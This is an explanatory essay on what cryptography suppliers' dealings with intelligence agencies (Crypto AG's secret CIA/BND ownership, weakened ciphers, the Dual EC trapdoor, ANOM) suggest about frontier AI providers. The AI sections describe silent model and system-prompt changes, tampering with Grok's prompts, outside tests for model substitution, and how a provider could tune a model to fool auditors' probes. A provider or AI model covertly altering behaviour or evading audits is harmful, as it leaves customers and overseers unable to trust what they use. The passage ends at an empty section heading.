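# What cryptography vendors' dealings with security agencies predict for frontier AI providers

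## What cryptography suppliers and AI providers sell, and why buyers must trust them

For about seventy years, security agencies have tried to influence the companies that sell encryption. These agencies intercept communications, gather intelligence or protect state systems, and include the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Germany's BND and Britain's GCHQ. Security agencies have bought encryption companies, paid them, taken them to court and persuaded them to cooperate, though some companies have refused. In 2025 and 2026, governments also made deals, and had disputes, with frontier AI providers, the companies that train and sell access to the most capable AI models. Decades of leaks, court files and declassified papers about the encryption dealings offer some evidence of how the AI dealings may go.

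The comparison is worth making because both kinds of company sell a product whose most important properties the buyer cannot inspect.

### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a secret number, and its length is measured in bits, the ones and zeros that make it up. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a cipher to the combination lock on a safe. If a burglar can't hear or feel any clue from the mechanism, he has to try one combination after another. Cryptographers call this a brute-force search.

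How long a search takes depends on the length of the key and the speed of the machine. In July 1998 EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher with 56-bit keys. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. It found the right key in 56 hours, after trying 24.8% of the possibilities by the count of the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton. At the same speed, a full search of three common key lengths would take very different times:

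| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | about 9 days |
| 128 bits | about 340 trillion trillion trillion | about 120 billion billion years |

A machine a billion times faster would still need 120 billion years for the 128-bit key. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so the computing required is seldom why a commercial product has a short key.

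### Why a weak cipher looks like a strong one

Key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. To reach that limit, the cipher must have no shortcuts, meaning methods that recover the message without trying all the keys. The buyer can read the key length in the brochure, but Blaze and colleagues warned that nobody can be certain, just from studying a cipher, that it has no shortcut.

Examining the output helps a buyer even less. Suppose a company sells a machine that generates its own 128-bit keys, but a hidden rule computes each key from a starting number of only 40 bits. The keys look random, the messages decrypt properly, and a 128-bit machine without the hidden rule could have produced any one of the keys. Yet somebody who knows the rule can try every starting number in 12 seconds. Cryptographers would say that the machine has an effective key length of 40 bits, because an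 attacker who knows the rule has to search only 2^40 possibilities. The cipher is exploitable because it looks sound to its buyer but can be broken by an agency that knows the rule.

Something close to this happened by accident when a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some lines from its encryption software because his debugging tools had flagged them as probable errors. The lines had supplied most of the randomness for generating keys, and without them only 15 bits remained, or 32,768 possible starting values. The fault went out in September 2006 and stayed until May 2008, even though anyone could read the source code (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*).

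A deliberate saboteur can make a flaw harder to detect. Schneier and colleagues describe research, begun by Adam Young and Moti Yung in the 1990s, on replacing an honest encryption program with one that leaks the secret key through its ordinary output. No practical test of the output alone can tell the two programs apart. A good saboteur also wants a plausible excuse, such as carelessness, which could have explained the Debian flaw. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, records that the Swiss manufacturer Crypto AG usually told customers who found weaknesses that the algorithm was old and an improved version was coming.

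Published ciphers require less trust than secret ones because outside experts can study them. DES had been public for almost twenty years when Blaze and colleagues reported that experts had studied it extensively and thought highly of its design, except for its short key. Crypto Museum similarly says that it has become extremely hard to hide a weakness in software from standard randomness tests and academic reviewers. But few buyers examine the particular product they buy, and Debian's users were relying on a well-studied program that somebody had changed.

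The NSA described this gap in *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a page from its secret budget request that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The page covers a project to alter the designs of commercial products so that the agency could exploit them, and adds: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact."

### What an AI provider sells

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the provider adjusts during training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples of the behaviour it wants. Developers don't write this behaviour line by line, and nobody can work it out by reading the weights the way they could read a program. Some companies release their weights so that others can run the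 model themselves. The leading American providers mostly keep theirs private and sell access, so customers send text to the provider's computers and get text back.

Providers control a model first through training and then through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It might fix the tone, supply the date or rule out a subject. Developers who build products on a model can add their own instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out an order of authority for such instructions, in which users and developers can change many defaults but cannot override OpenAI's hard rules.

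The usage policy sets rules for the customer instead of the model, listing what people may and may not do with the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, forbids weapons design and tracking people without their consent, among other things. Anthropic monitors for violations and can throttle, suspend or cut off an offender. A maker of cipher machines normally has no such power once the machine has left the factory. It normally cannot read the customer's messages either, whereas text sent to a hosted model normally reaches the provider's computers in readable form.

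### A product that changes under the same name

A hosted model can change overnight, whereas a cipher machine stays the same until somebody opens it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the components behind a public model name: the weights, one or more system prompts, search components, misuse filters, settings, the hardware and the software that runs on it. Providers update each of these on its own schedule, often without changing the name. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of that code over two months, for six model names. None of the names resolved to a stable configuration, including the dated versions that OpenAI offers to customers who want a fixed model. A safety test of a named model in March may therefore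 describe a configuration that no longer exists in April, although the code can change because of routine maintenance, so these results don't show that the models behaved differently from week to week.

Small changes by a provider can make its product worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days later. Two changes in March had already made the tool worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

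Customers noticed the problem with Claude before Anthropic could reproduce it, but they could not work out the cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported widespread speculation that the company had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or to free computers for newer models. Anthropic denied this, and its later account of three separate mistakes is detailed and plausible. But only Anthropic was in a position to know the cause, so users had to rely on its explanation.

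The same instruction channel can be misused or mishandled. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of Grok, the model on the social network X, which required no retraining.

Researchers are building tools to catch such changes from outside. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two possible first words of the reply are almost exactly tied for most probable. When asked repeatedly at the setting that minimises randomness, the model sometimes returns one word and sometimes the other. Even a slight change in the weights breaks the tie and shifts the mix of replies. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best technique that needs no inside access. The team tried it on 131 live services from 34 providers and found usable prompts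 for most of them. A new instruction, faulty routing or a new graphics chip can also shift the mix, and the method can't identify who made the change or for whom.

Some substitutions are harder to detect. A provider might answer only a fraction of requests with a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test for this, which has to allow for the many harmless differences between honest providers' settings. Ristea and Mavroudis raise a worse possibility. A provider that knows which questions the auditors ask can tune a new version to answer them exactly as the old one did, and even unlimited queries would not expose the change.

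One proposed remedy is hardware that issues a cryptographic certificate of what it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the customer must still trust the chip maker, and that the design does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to certify a fake machine. The false certificate would not let them read what an honest machine was already processing, but they could use it to add the fake machine to the network.

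### Why agencies want access, and how they get it

Terrorists, hostile armies and foreign governments encrypt their messages too, and an agency that cannot read them may miss an attack or misjudge a war. After the Snowden leaks, the office that oversees US intelligence argued that the agencies would be failing at their job if they did not try to defeat adversaries' encryption.

An agency's method depends on its relationship with the supplier, and four kinds of relationship cover most known cases. The closest is ownership, where the agency buys the company, perhaps through a front, and then decides what the engineers build, as the CIA and the BND did with Crypto AG.

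An agency can also pay a company it does not own to make a design choice or provide access. For 2013 the NSA requested $254.9 million for the project described in *SIGINT Enabling*, including about $215 million for contract services. "Contract services" is a broad heading, so the sum that went to product makers is unknown. *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 2013), a joint investigation by the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica, found no company names in the documents.

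A company has less choice when a court or a statute orders it to help. Such orders often forbid the company to discuss them, and Ball and colleagues noted that executives who defy a secret order can face fines or jail. When they reported that Microsoft had given the NSA access to its email and chat services, Microsoft replied that it had only complied with lawful demands. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company helped willingly or was forced to.

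The fourth relation is pressure from a government that is a very large customer, or that issues a licence the company needs. The company is under no order and may lawfully refuse, but it may then lose the customer or the licence. In the mid-1990s an American firm that wanted to export mass-market software with encryption generally had to keep to 40-bit keys, and officials decided on anything stronger case by case. The key length of DES also came out of a negotiation. IBM had designed DES in the 1970s with 64-bit keys, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. The result was public, so Schneier and colleagues do not class it as secret sabotage.

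Agencies also steal keys and break into computers, which they can do without any relationship with the supplier. Proof that an agency could read a product's traffic is therefore not proof that the manufacturer helped.

### Three questions for the record

The first question in each case is whether the state sought hidden access or control, and whether it got it. In encryption this usually means a backdoor, a hidden or reserved way past the protection known to someone other than the user. With a hosted AI model it could mean reading customers' conversations or secretly steering the model's answers through its system prompt or training.

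Suppliers can also tailor versions of a product to one class of customer. The 40-bit export software was weaker than what Americans could buy at home, whereas AI providers have so far mainly offered their own governments versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its rules to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

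Vendor neutrality is a supplier's claim that it serves all customers alike and gives no state a hidden advantage over them. OpenAI has made a related promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but customers do not see all of those messages. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and states that other chats use versions it does not publish. A Brazilian or Indonesian ministry that relies on a promise like OpenAI's has to judge what the company would do if the US government asked it to make an exception.

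## Crypto AG: a supplier secretly owned by intelligence agencies

Crypto AG made cipher machines in the Swiss canton of Zug and sold them to governments and armies. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that more than 120 countries bought them. The CIA and the BND secretly owned the company in equal shares from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 1994 until 2018.

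Most of the inside story comes from leaked documents. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified files, describes them as a 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* draws on both, and the museum's two curators advised the journalists who obtained them. The figures for the operation's success therefore come from the agencies that ran it. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, judged the CIA history genuine but wrong on some details about Switzerland.

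### A handshake between friends

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer who earned about $8.6 million during the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine. William Friedman, the Army codebreaker who evaluated the machine, became his close friend and later the NSA's first chief cryptologist. After the war, most countries encrypted their messages with Hagelin equipment, and American codebreakers could read them. Hagelin's next model, the CX-52, threatened to end that access because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated every existing method of attack.

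In January 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, and that the CIA control sales of the new model. In return Hagelin would get $700,000, a consulting fee of $600 a month and help moving his family to the United States. The approving committee rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin, and a revised version failed in 1951. Crypto Museum records that Hagelin behaved as if there were an agreement. He kept the Americans informed about his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

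By 1953 Hagelin and the United States had an unwritten understanding. According to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), its main terms were that Hagelin would sell inferior machines to countries outside the friendly group and that the United States would have the first chance to buy his company when he retired. The NSA's predecessor also pressed him to comply by threatening to release more surplus copies of his wartime machine, which were already flooding the market in breach of his contract. He lost sales because of the restrictions, and in 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he quietly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

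Hagelin had meanwhile moved his business to Switzerland, where Crypto AG opened in 1952. Sweden taxed him heavily, and its signals intelligence service had objected to sales to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. The move was also good for business because, as the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation observed, Swiss firms benefit abroad from their country's neutral image, and other governments have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland.

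### From withholding strong machines to supplying weak ones

The CIA took over the talks in 1958 and first tried to buy the company for $2 million, with a German businessman as its public owner. Accountants then valued the firm at less, and the NSA, whose experts were evenly divided, withdrew its support in October 1959. The CIA settled for a licensing contract, signed on November 10, 1960. Hagelin received $600,000 for lost sales, plus $75,000 a year as a consultant for at least five years. He could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart attached to the contract governed sales to everyone else.

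Intelligence officers call this a denial operation because it is meant to keep strong equipment out of certain hands. The arrangement later expanded to supplying customers with machines the agencies could exploit. Brazil had bought a version of the CX-52 that took its key from a random tape, a method that is unbreakable if the tape is truly random and never reused. Hagelin persuaded the Brazilians to swap those machines for an exploitable model. From 1963 the CIA also paid him $10,000 a year to pursue sales in countries that might never be profitable but where the NSA wanted exploitable machines in use.

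The larger change began in 1965, when Crypto AG decided to replace its mechanical machines with electronic ones. Its engineers had almost no experience with electronics, and the NSA offered to design the part that scrambles messages, delivering a first version that March. By 1967, according to Crypto Museum, the arrangement had become a way to place exploitable machines anywhere in the world, which neither agency had planned when the contract began.

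### The purchase of June 1970

Hagelin was in his seventies by then, and his age had attracted other buyers. In January 1967 a French official offered to buy Crypto AG for the French and German governments. Hagelin told his CIA case officer, but the agencies hesitated for two years. The NSA would not accept the French as partners and at first saw no need for a purchase, because it thought most customers were too careless to protect their messages anyway. The CIA and the BND expected customers to become more careful, and they eventually agreed to buy the company together without the French.

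They completed the sale on June 4, 1970. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while the American magazine Coffee or Die gives it as $5.75 million. Both may describe the same payment, because 25 million francs was worth about $5.8 million at the 1970 rate of roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar.

The buyers used several intermediaries to hide their ownership. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, which belonged to whoever physically held its bearer shares. A German federal property office gave the purchase money to a trust company in Munich, which paid Hagelin and received the shares. The trust company passed them to the property office, which passed them to the BND. The Liechtenstein lawyers therefore thought the trust company was the owner, and the trust company thought the property office was. On June 12 the BND transferred half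 the shares to the CIA in a private memorandum, so none of the intermediaries knew that the Americans were involved.

The electronics company Siemens was supposed to be the public owner and pay half the price, but it backed out in December 1969. It agreed instead to pose as the owner if anyone asked, which was believable because Siemens engineers sat on an advisory board that helped Crypto AG with new products. Siemens also supplied the next chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew nothing about cryptology and took a course at the NSA before he started in January 1976. According to Dobson, Siemens collected a 5% licence fee.

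Almost nobody at Crypto AG knew any of this, so the agencies now had to run a company full of competent people without telling them its real purpose.

### How the agencies weakened the machines

An electronic cipher machine of the period generated a long stream of bits and combined it with the message, and the receiving machine generated the same stream and removed it. A common way to generate the stream was a shift register, which is a row of cells, for example 16, that each hold a one or a zero. At every step each bit moves one place to the left, and the leftmost bit joins the stream. The machine then fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the bits in a few chosen cells, counting one plus one as zero.

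If the designer chooses the cells well, a 16-cell register goes through 65,535 different patterns before it repeats, and its output looks random. But each new bit is a simple sum of earlier ones, so anyone who obtains 32 consecutive bits can work out the wiring and the starting pattern, and then the entire stream. Serious designs therefore combine several registers or add more complicated rules, and a designer who wants to hide a weakness in one has many places to put it.

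Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, found a way to build a shift register whose output looked random but that his agency could break. The NSA still needed expensive purpose-built machines to break it. A popular 1998 article claimed that Crypto AG devices transmitted the secret key along with the message. Crypto Museum found only one that did so, a voice encryptor that hid the key in its opening signal. In the others, the backdoor was a cipher weak enough for an agency with the right knowledge and enough computing power to break.

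Jenks first tried his idea on the mechanical CX-52. Users could accidentally set up that machine so that its pattern soon repeated, which made it easy to break. Jenks's version repeated much less often, but anyone who knew the rule could predict how its wheels moved. Hagelin knew of this weakness and did not disclose it, and Crypto AG advertised the machine as the more secure model. Customers ordered it in large numbers.

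The agencies could also weaken a machine without changing its hardware. The security of Hagelin's mechanical machines depended on how the user set them up, so the CIA and the NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals. Different customers then got different advice on secure operation, which made identical machines more secure for some customers than for others.

After 1970, each partner had its own way to influence Crypto AG's designs. German codebreakers told Siemens what they wanted, and Siemens passed it on as technical advice through the advisory board. The NSA worked through a CIA cover company called Intercom Associates, whose staff visited Zug as consultants. When the agencies wanted a modern machine built around a microprocessor, they went to Motorola, which programmed the NSA's algorithm into it. The agencies let Motorola's chief executive believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

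### The HC-500 crisis of 1979

The HC-500 series machines, which Motorola helped to develop, went on sale in early 1977. Jenks had expected their algorithm to last at least 20 years. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know the secret, showed that he could break it with about 100 characters of known plaintext.

In a known-plaintext attack, the eavesdropper has both the scrambled and the original form of part of a message. An outsider can guess some of the original text because official messages are full of standard openings, dates and titles. Comparing the two forms reveals the part of the machine's bit stream that scrambled the text, which is at least 500 bits for 100 characters. Those bits were enough to recover the HC-500's entire stream, which a sound cipher would have prevented.

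Crypto AG had sold more than 1,700 of the machines by then. An NSA mathematician, Dave Frasier, designed a replacement algorithm that blocked Spörndli's attack. To install it on the portable model, a technician had to solder three new memory chips onto the circuit board in place of the old ones. The NSA and the German codebreakers could still break the new version, though it was considerably harder.

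In June the Argentine navy discovered the weakness for itself and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The military government was throwing its opponents out of aircraft, and Wagner feared it might do the same to him. He offered the NSA's repair at once, and the officers accepted it. They mainly wanted Crypto AG to keep quiet about the flaw so that they could use it against their neighbours.

The repair was only a stopgap. With help from Swedish intelligence, the partners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. His new algorithm went into all HC-500 machines from 1981. It withstood an advanced known-plaintext attack but was just as exploitable as the one before. Widman talked openly with customers about the old weaknesses and gave them Crypto AG's usual answer that a better version was coming. This worked, and each complaint gave Crypto AG a reason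 to open the customer's machines and install the next exploitable cipher.

Customers also had limited alternatives. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman argued that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could be confident because the NSA had a say in the decision.

### What the agencies could read, and what they did with it

In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29% or less, so about half of its success with foreign ciphers depended on one company. The results for different kinds of machine around 1980 varied widely:

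| Machines | Share of intercepted messages the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin models | 82% |
| CX-52 (mechanical) | 50% |
| Crypto AG's electronic models | 96% |
| New models from Gretag | 7% |

Gretag, another Swiss manufacturer, sold the same kind of product to many of the same governments but was outside the agencies' control. The gap between 96% and 7% is the best available measure of how much controlling the supplier helped the agencies, though an imperfect one, because customers who chose Gretag may also have been more careful with their keys. It does show that a commercial firm of the time could build machines whose messages the NSA usually could not read.

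The agencies had tried to win control of Gretag since the 1950s, but its founder, Edgar Gretener, would not cooperate, and its later owner did not want to sell a profitable business. A former BND officer wrote that the agencies cut prices to keep customers away from Gretag and ran smear campaigns against its machines. AT&T bought the firm in 1991 after pressure from the CIA. BND sources told Crypto Museum that Western services approached every new firm in the field and offered help with algorithms and export licences in exchange for products whose traffic they could read. The museum's list of companies under some degree of control includes Siemens, Motorola and Philips, which built a weakened machine for Turkey.

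Supporters of the operation can point to the events it covered. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, lists the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 and the bombing of a Berlin discotheque in 1986. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. During the American invasion of Panama in 1989, decrypted messages revealed that the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. Dobson also defends the operation on ethical grounds, arguing that it targeted the messages of states, some of which sponsored terrorism, and not those of private citizens. It is harder to establish how far the decrypts changed any of these events, because the relevant policy records remain largely secret.

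In the 1970s, six South American dictatorships cooperated to hunt down and kill their opponents in a campaign known as Operation Condor. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that they used Crypto AG's machines without realising who owned the company. Dobson concludes that the CIA and BND knew about the abuses in detail and did not act, which is the strongest case against the operation. Dobson also notes that governments had only recently begun to accept a duty to protect human rights abroad.

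The operation missed the United States' main rivals almost entirely. Greg Miller of the Washington Post, one of the reporters who broke the story, wrote that the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. Several Soviet allies, including Hungary and Romania, are on the list of targets, however. In 1988 Swiss police learned that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to obtain the machines through third parties. Iraq largely left the market when Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. The traffic the operation exposed came mostly from poorer countries, neutral states and some of the owners' allies.

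The idea of NOBUS ("nobody but us") would require the owners to keep the weaknesses to themselves, but they did not. Britain's GCHQ received the results. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France ran a secret alliance called Maximator, whose members shared what they knew about the machines' algorithms. During the Falklands War in 1982, the NSA refused to help the British, but the Dutch navy showed GCHQ how to read messages from the Argentine machines. After the war, the Argentines suspected that the British had read their messages. Widman told them that the British had broken only their old voice scramblers, and they kept buying from Crypto AG.

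### Engineers who made the ciphers too strong

Crypto AG's staff caused some of the worst trouble by doing their jobs well. In 1978 Egypt complained about one of Crypto AG's machines, and Spörndli, who did not know the company's purpose, redesigned the cipher into one that nobody could break. The NSA won the internal argument that followed, and Egypt received the agency's version.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired weak algorithms whenever customers found them. In 1976 the NSA learned that he had strengthened a voice encryptor for the Syrian army, one of the agency's most valuable targets. Wagner fired him in March 1977. The NSA and the CIA had opposed the dismissal because they thought an angry former employee would be more dangerous than a disloyal current one. The NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge. In 2020 Frutiger gave a Swiss newspaper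 a different account, saying he had knowingly worked with the agencies and then left for reasons of conscience.

Mengia Caflisch, an engineer hired soon after Frutiger's departure, broke the HC-500's cipher and then began designing unbreakable ones. By the time the NSA noticed her design for a data encryptor, the factory had 50 of the machines too far along in production to alter. The agency allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

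In 1977 the former development chief told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered it to build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to check. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, when it got one from a neighbouring country. A year later, even with the insider's account and a machine to examine, its experts reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the documentation.

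### Hans Bühler's arrest

The operation came closest to exposure in Iran, one of Crypto AG's most loyal customers. On March 14, 1992, the salesman Hans Bühler flew to Tehran on business, and the authorities there arrested him for spying. He had sold the machines for years without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Dobson and colleagues write that Iran had begun to suspect the equipment. But Crypto Museum notes that the Iranians never raised this suspicion in their accusations, and that the CIA thought they wanted to trade him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested.

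Iran set bail at $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused, and the BND sent the entire sum to Crypto AG through a German government office. Bühler came home in January 1993, badly shaken by nine months of imprisonment and questioning. He felt the company had done too little for him, and he began telling journalists that its machines contained backdoors. Crypto AG fired him in March, again against the wishes of its owners, and later paid him 250,000 francs to settle the matter.

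The Swiss police reopened their inquiry in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers. Only two could describe manipulation from their own knowledge. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German money behind it, and closed the case in 1995. That December, the Baltimore Sun published details of a 1975 meeting at Motorola. The minutes listed an NSA employee among the participants. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". In 2000, a successor argued that the company's ownership structure made outside influence impossible, although the structure was meant to hide that influence.

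Customers had heard plenty of rumours by then, but many kept buying. Switching suppliers cost money, and few governments could find out whether the next company was any better. Egypt finally moved its business to the Austrian firm Mils, which, according to the leaked documents, the BND also controlled.

### Why the Germans left

The partners had agreed at the start that all NATO members, along with Sweden and Switzerland, could buy secure machines. The NSA later removed Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey from the list, and by the late 1980s Portugal and Belgium as well. The BND objected to selling allies machines whose messages could be read, and wanted Crypto AG to keep a second, secure set of algorithms for them. German officials carried on anyway, and German codebreakers received the Americans' intercepts.

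That position became harder to hold after the Cold War, when Germany was helping to build the European Union. Dobson describes Germany's growing unease at spying on Italy and Greece while planning a common foreign policy with them. Germany also had practical reasons to sell. Crypto AG no longer made the profits that the BND had used to finance other operations and would soon need new money, and Bühler's interviews had made exposure look likely. The CIA paid $17.1 million for the German half of the shares and became sole owner on June 30, 1994. Widman, who retired soon afterwards, had seen joint ownership as a way for the two sides to keep each other honest.

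The CIA promised to continue sharing the results and, according to its own records, it did. A BND officer recalled that the Americans changed some of the algorithms after the split, so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them and had to rely on Swedish help.

### What Switzerland knew

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. Officially, the Swiss government had known nothing. After the story broke in 2020, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a parliamentary oversight body, investigated for nine months. Its most useful evidence was a set of old files that the intelligence service had stored in a converted army bunker, which showed what the service had learned in 1993.

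The service used the information to break the weak ciphers itself. It collected customer lists and technical details, at first on its own and later with American consent. When the police were investigating the company in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. Its chiefs also kept the secret from successive defence ministers. In 2017 the director of the successor agency refused to accept a written note on the matter. The delegation concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, and that it had been wrong to keep the secret from ministers.

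The delegation found that Swiss law allows Swiss intelligence to use a Swiss company together with a foreign service to spy on other countries, and that the operation then no longer counts as illegal espionage. A Swiss address therefore did not legally guarantee a foreign customer neutrality, even when the Swiss state was fully informed. The delegation asked the government to decide in advance who must approve such arrangements.

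Every check confirmed that the machines Crypto AG sold to Swiss authorities were sound. The delegation credited this to the government's ability to inspect the devices and influence their design, which it thought possible only with domestic suppliers. But a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government, including its intelligence services. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) on the blog Electrospaces, Swiss television identified the firm as Omnisec, whose private customers included the bank UBS. The leaked documents list Omnisec among the companies the agencies owned.

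### The sale and the exposure

By the 1990s Crypto AG was losing its value to the CIA. Academic scrutiny had made weaknesses in ciphers harder to hide, although the NSA later tried to hide one in a random-number generator in RSA Security's software. Software was replacing cipher machines, and internet traffic was harder to intercept than radio.

In January 2018 the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought Crypto AG's product line and international contracts, and a group of managers took over the Swiss business. The old company went into liquidation. On February 11, 2020, the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television reported the agencies' secret ownership. The Swiss government suspended the export licences of Linde's new company, which may well have known nothing about the CIA. By July the company planned to lay off 83 of its 85 employees. The delegation later found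 no legal justification for the suspension. The CIA has given a Glomar response to a request for records on Crypto AG, neither confirming nor denying that it has any. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, published the letter.

By then the FBI had begun to run a secure-communications supplier of its own. In 2018 it closed down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and a former distributor offered agents control of a new product called ANOM. The FBI paid him $120,000 plus expenses. ANOM's phones attached a hidden master key to every message, which let the authorities decrypt and store a copy. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and the FBI's court filings describe about 12,000 devices used by more than 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries. In June 2021 the FBI and its partners announced the operation themselves, after reading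 some 27 million messages and arresting more than 800 people. ANOM's customers were very different from Crypto AG's, and a court had authorised the collection. But like the governments that bought from Crypto AG, they had checked that outsiders could not read their messages and then made the mistake of trusting a supplier whose ownership they could not check.

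## RSA Security and Juniper: a weak random-number generator made the default

RSA Security and Juniper Networks both shipped a random-number generator that came from the NSA. Both were established American companies that didn't belong to an intelligence agency, so a customer who checked their ownership would have found nothing odd. The generator's design left room for a trapdoor, a secret number that makes a problem easy for whoever holds it and hard for everyone else. RSA made the generator the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Juniper put it into firewalls, where an intruder replaced one of its constants and gained a way to read customers' traffic.

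### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

An encrypted connection uses random numbers from the start. Some become secret keys, and anyone who can guess those can read the messages. Others are nonces, which are sent unencrypted and used only once, so that neither side mistakes an old session for a new one.

Computers gather a little true randomness from physical events and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, called its state. Each time a program requests random bytes, the generator computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. These steps are deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including those used as encryption keys. Some outputs are sent unencrypted as nonces, which eavesdroppers can read, so a secure generator's outputs must reveal nothing about its state.

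### How the trapdoor works

RSA and Juniper used the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual EC. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes its mathematics and history.

An elliptic curve is the set of points whose coordinates, x and y, satisfy a certain equation. In the version of Dual EC that matters here, each coordinate is a 256-bit number. A rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third, and adding s copies of a point P gives a point written sP. Computing sP is quick even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP. Much of modern cryptography relies on that difficulty.

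Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s. To produce a block of random bytes, it does two things:

1. It computes sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240, which make 30 bytes.
2. It computes sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of sQ but needs sP. Without further information there is no way to get from one to the other. But some number d always exists for which P = dQ, and a person who knows d can find the next state as follows:

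1. Try all 65,536 possible values for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates.
2. Multiply each candidate point by d. The correct candidate is sQ, and d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The x-coordinate of that point is the next state.
3. Use each candidate state to predict the next output, and keep the one that matches the bytes that actually follow.

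Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, but they are mirror images and lead to the same state, so the attacker can use either. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door* (2007), Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson replaced Q with a point of their own so that they knew the secret number. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

The easiest way to create Q is to multiply P by a secret number, and whoever does that can quickly calculate d. If a designer instead derived Q from a public random string with a scrambling function, nobody would know d, and anyone could repeat the calculation to check how Q was made. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published Dual EC without explaining where Q came from.

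### How Dual EC became a standard

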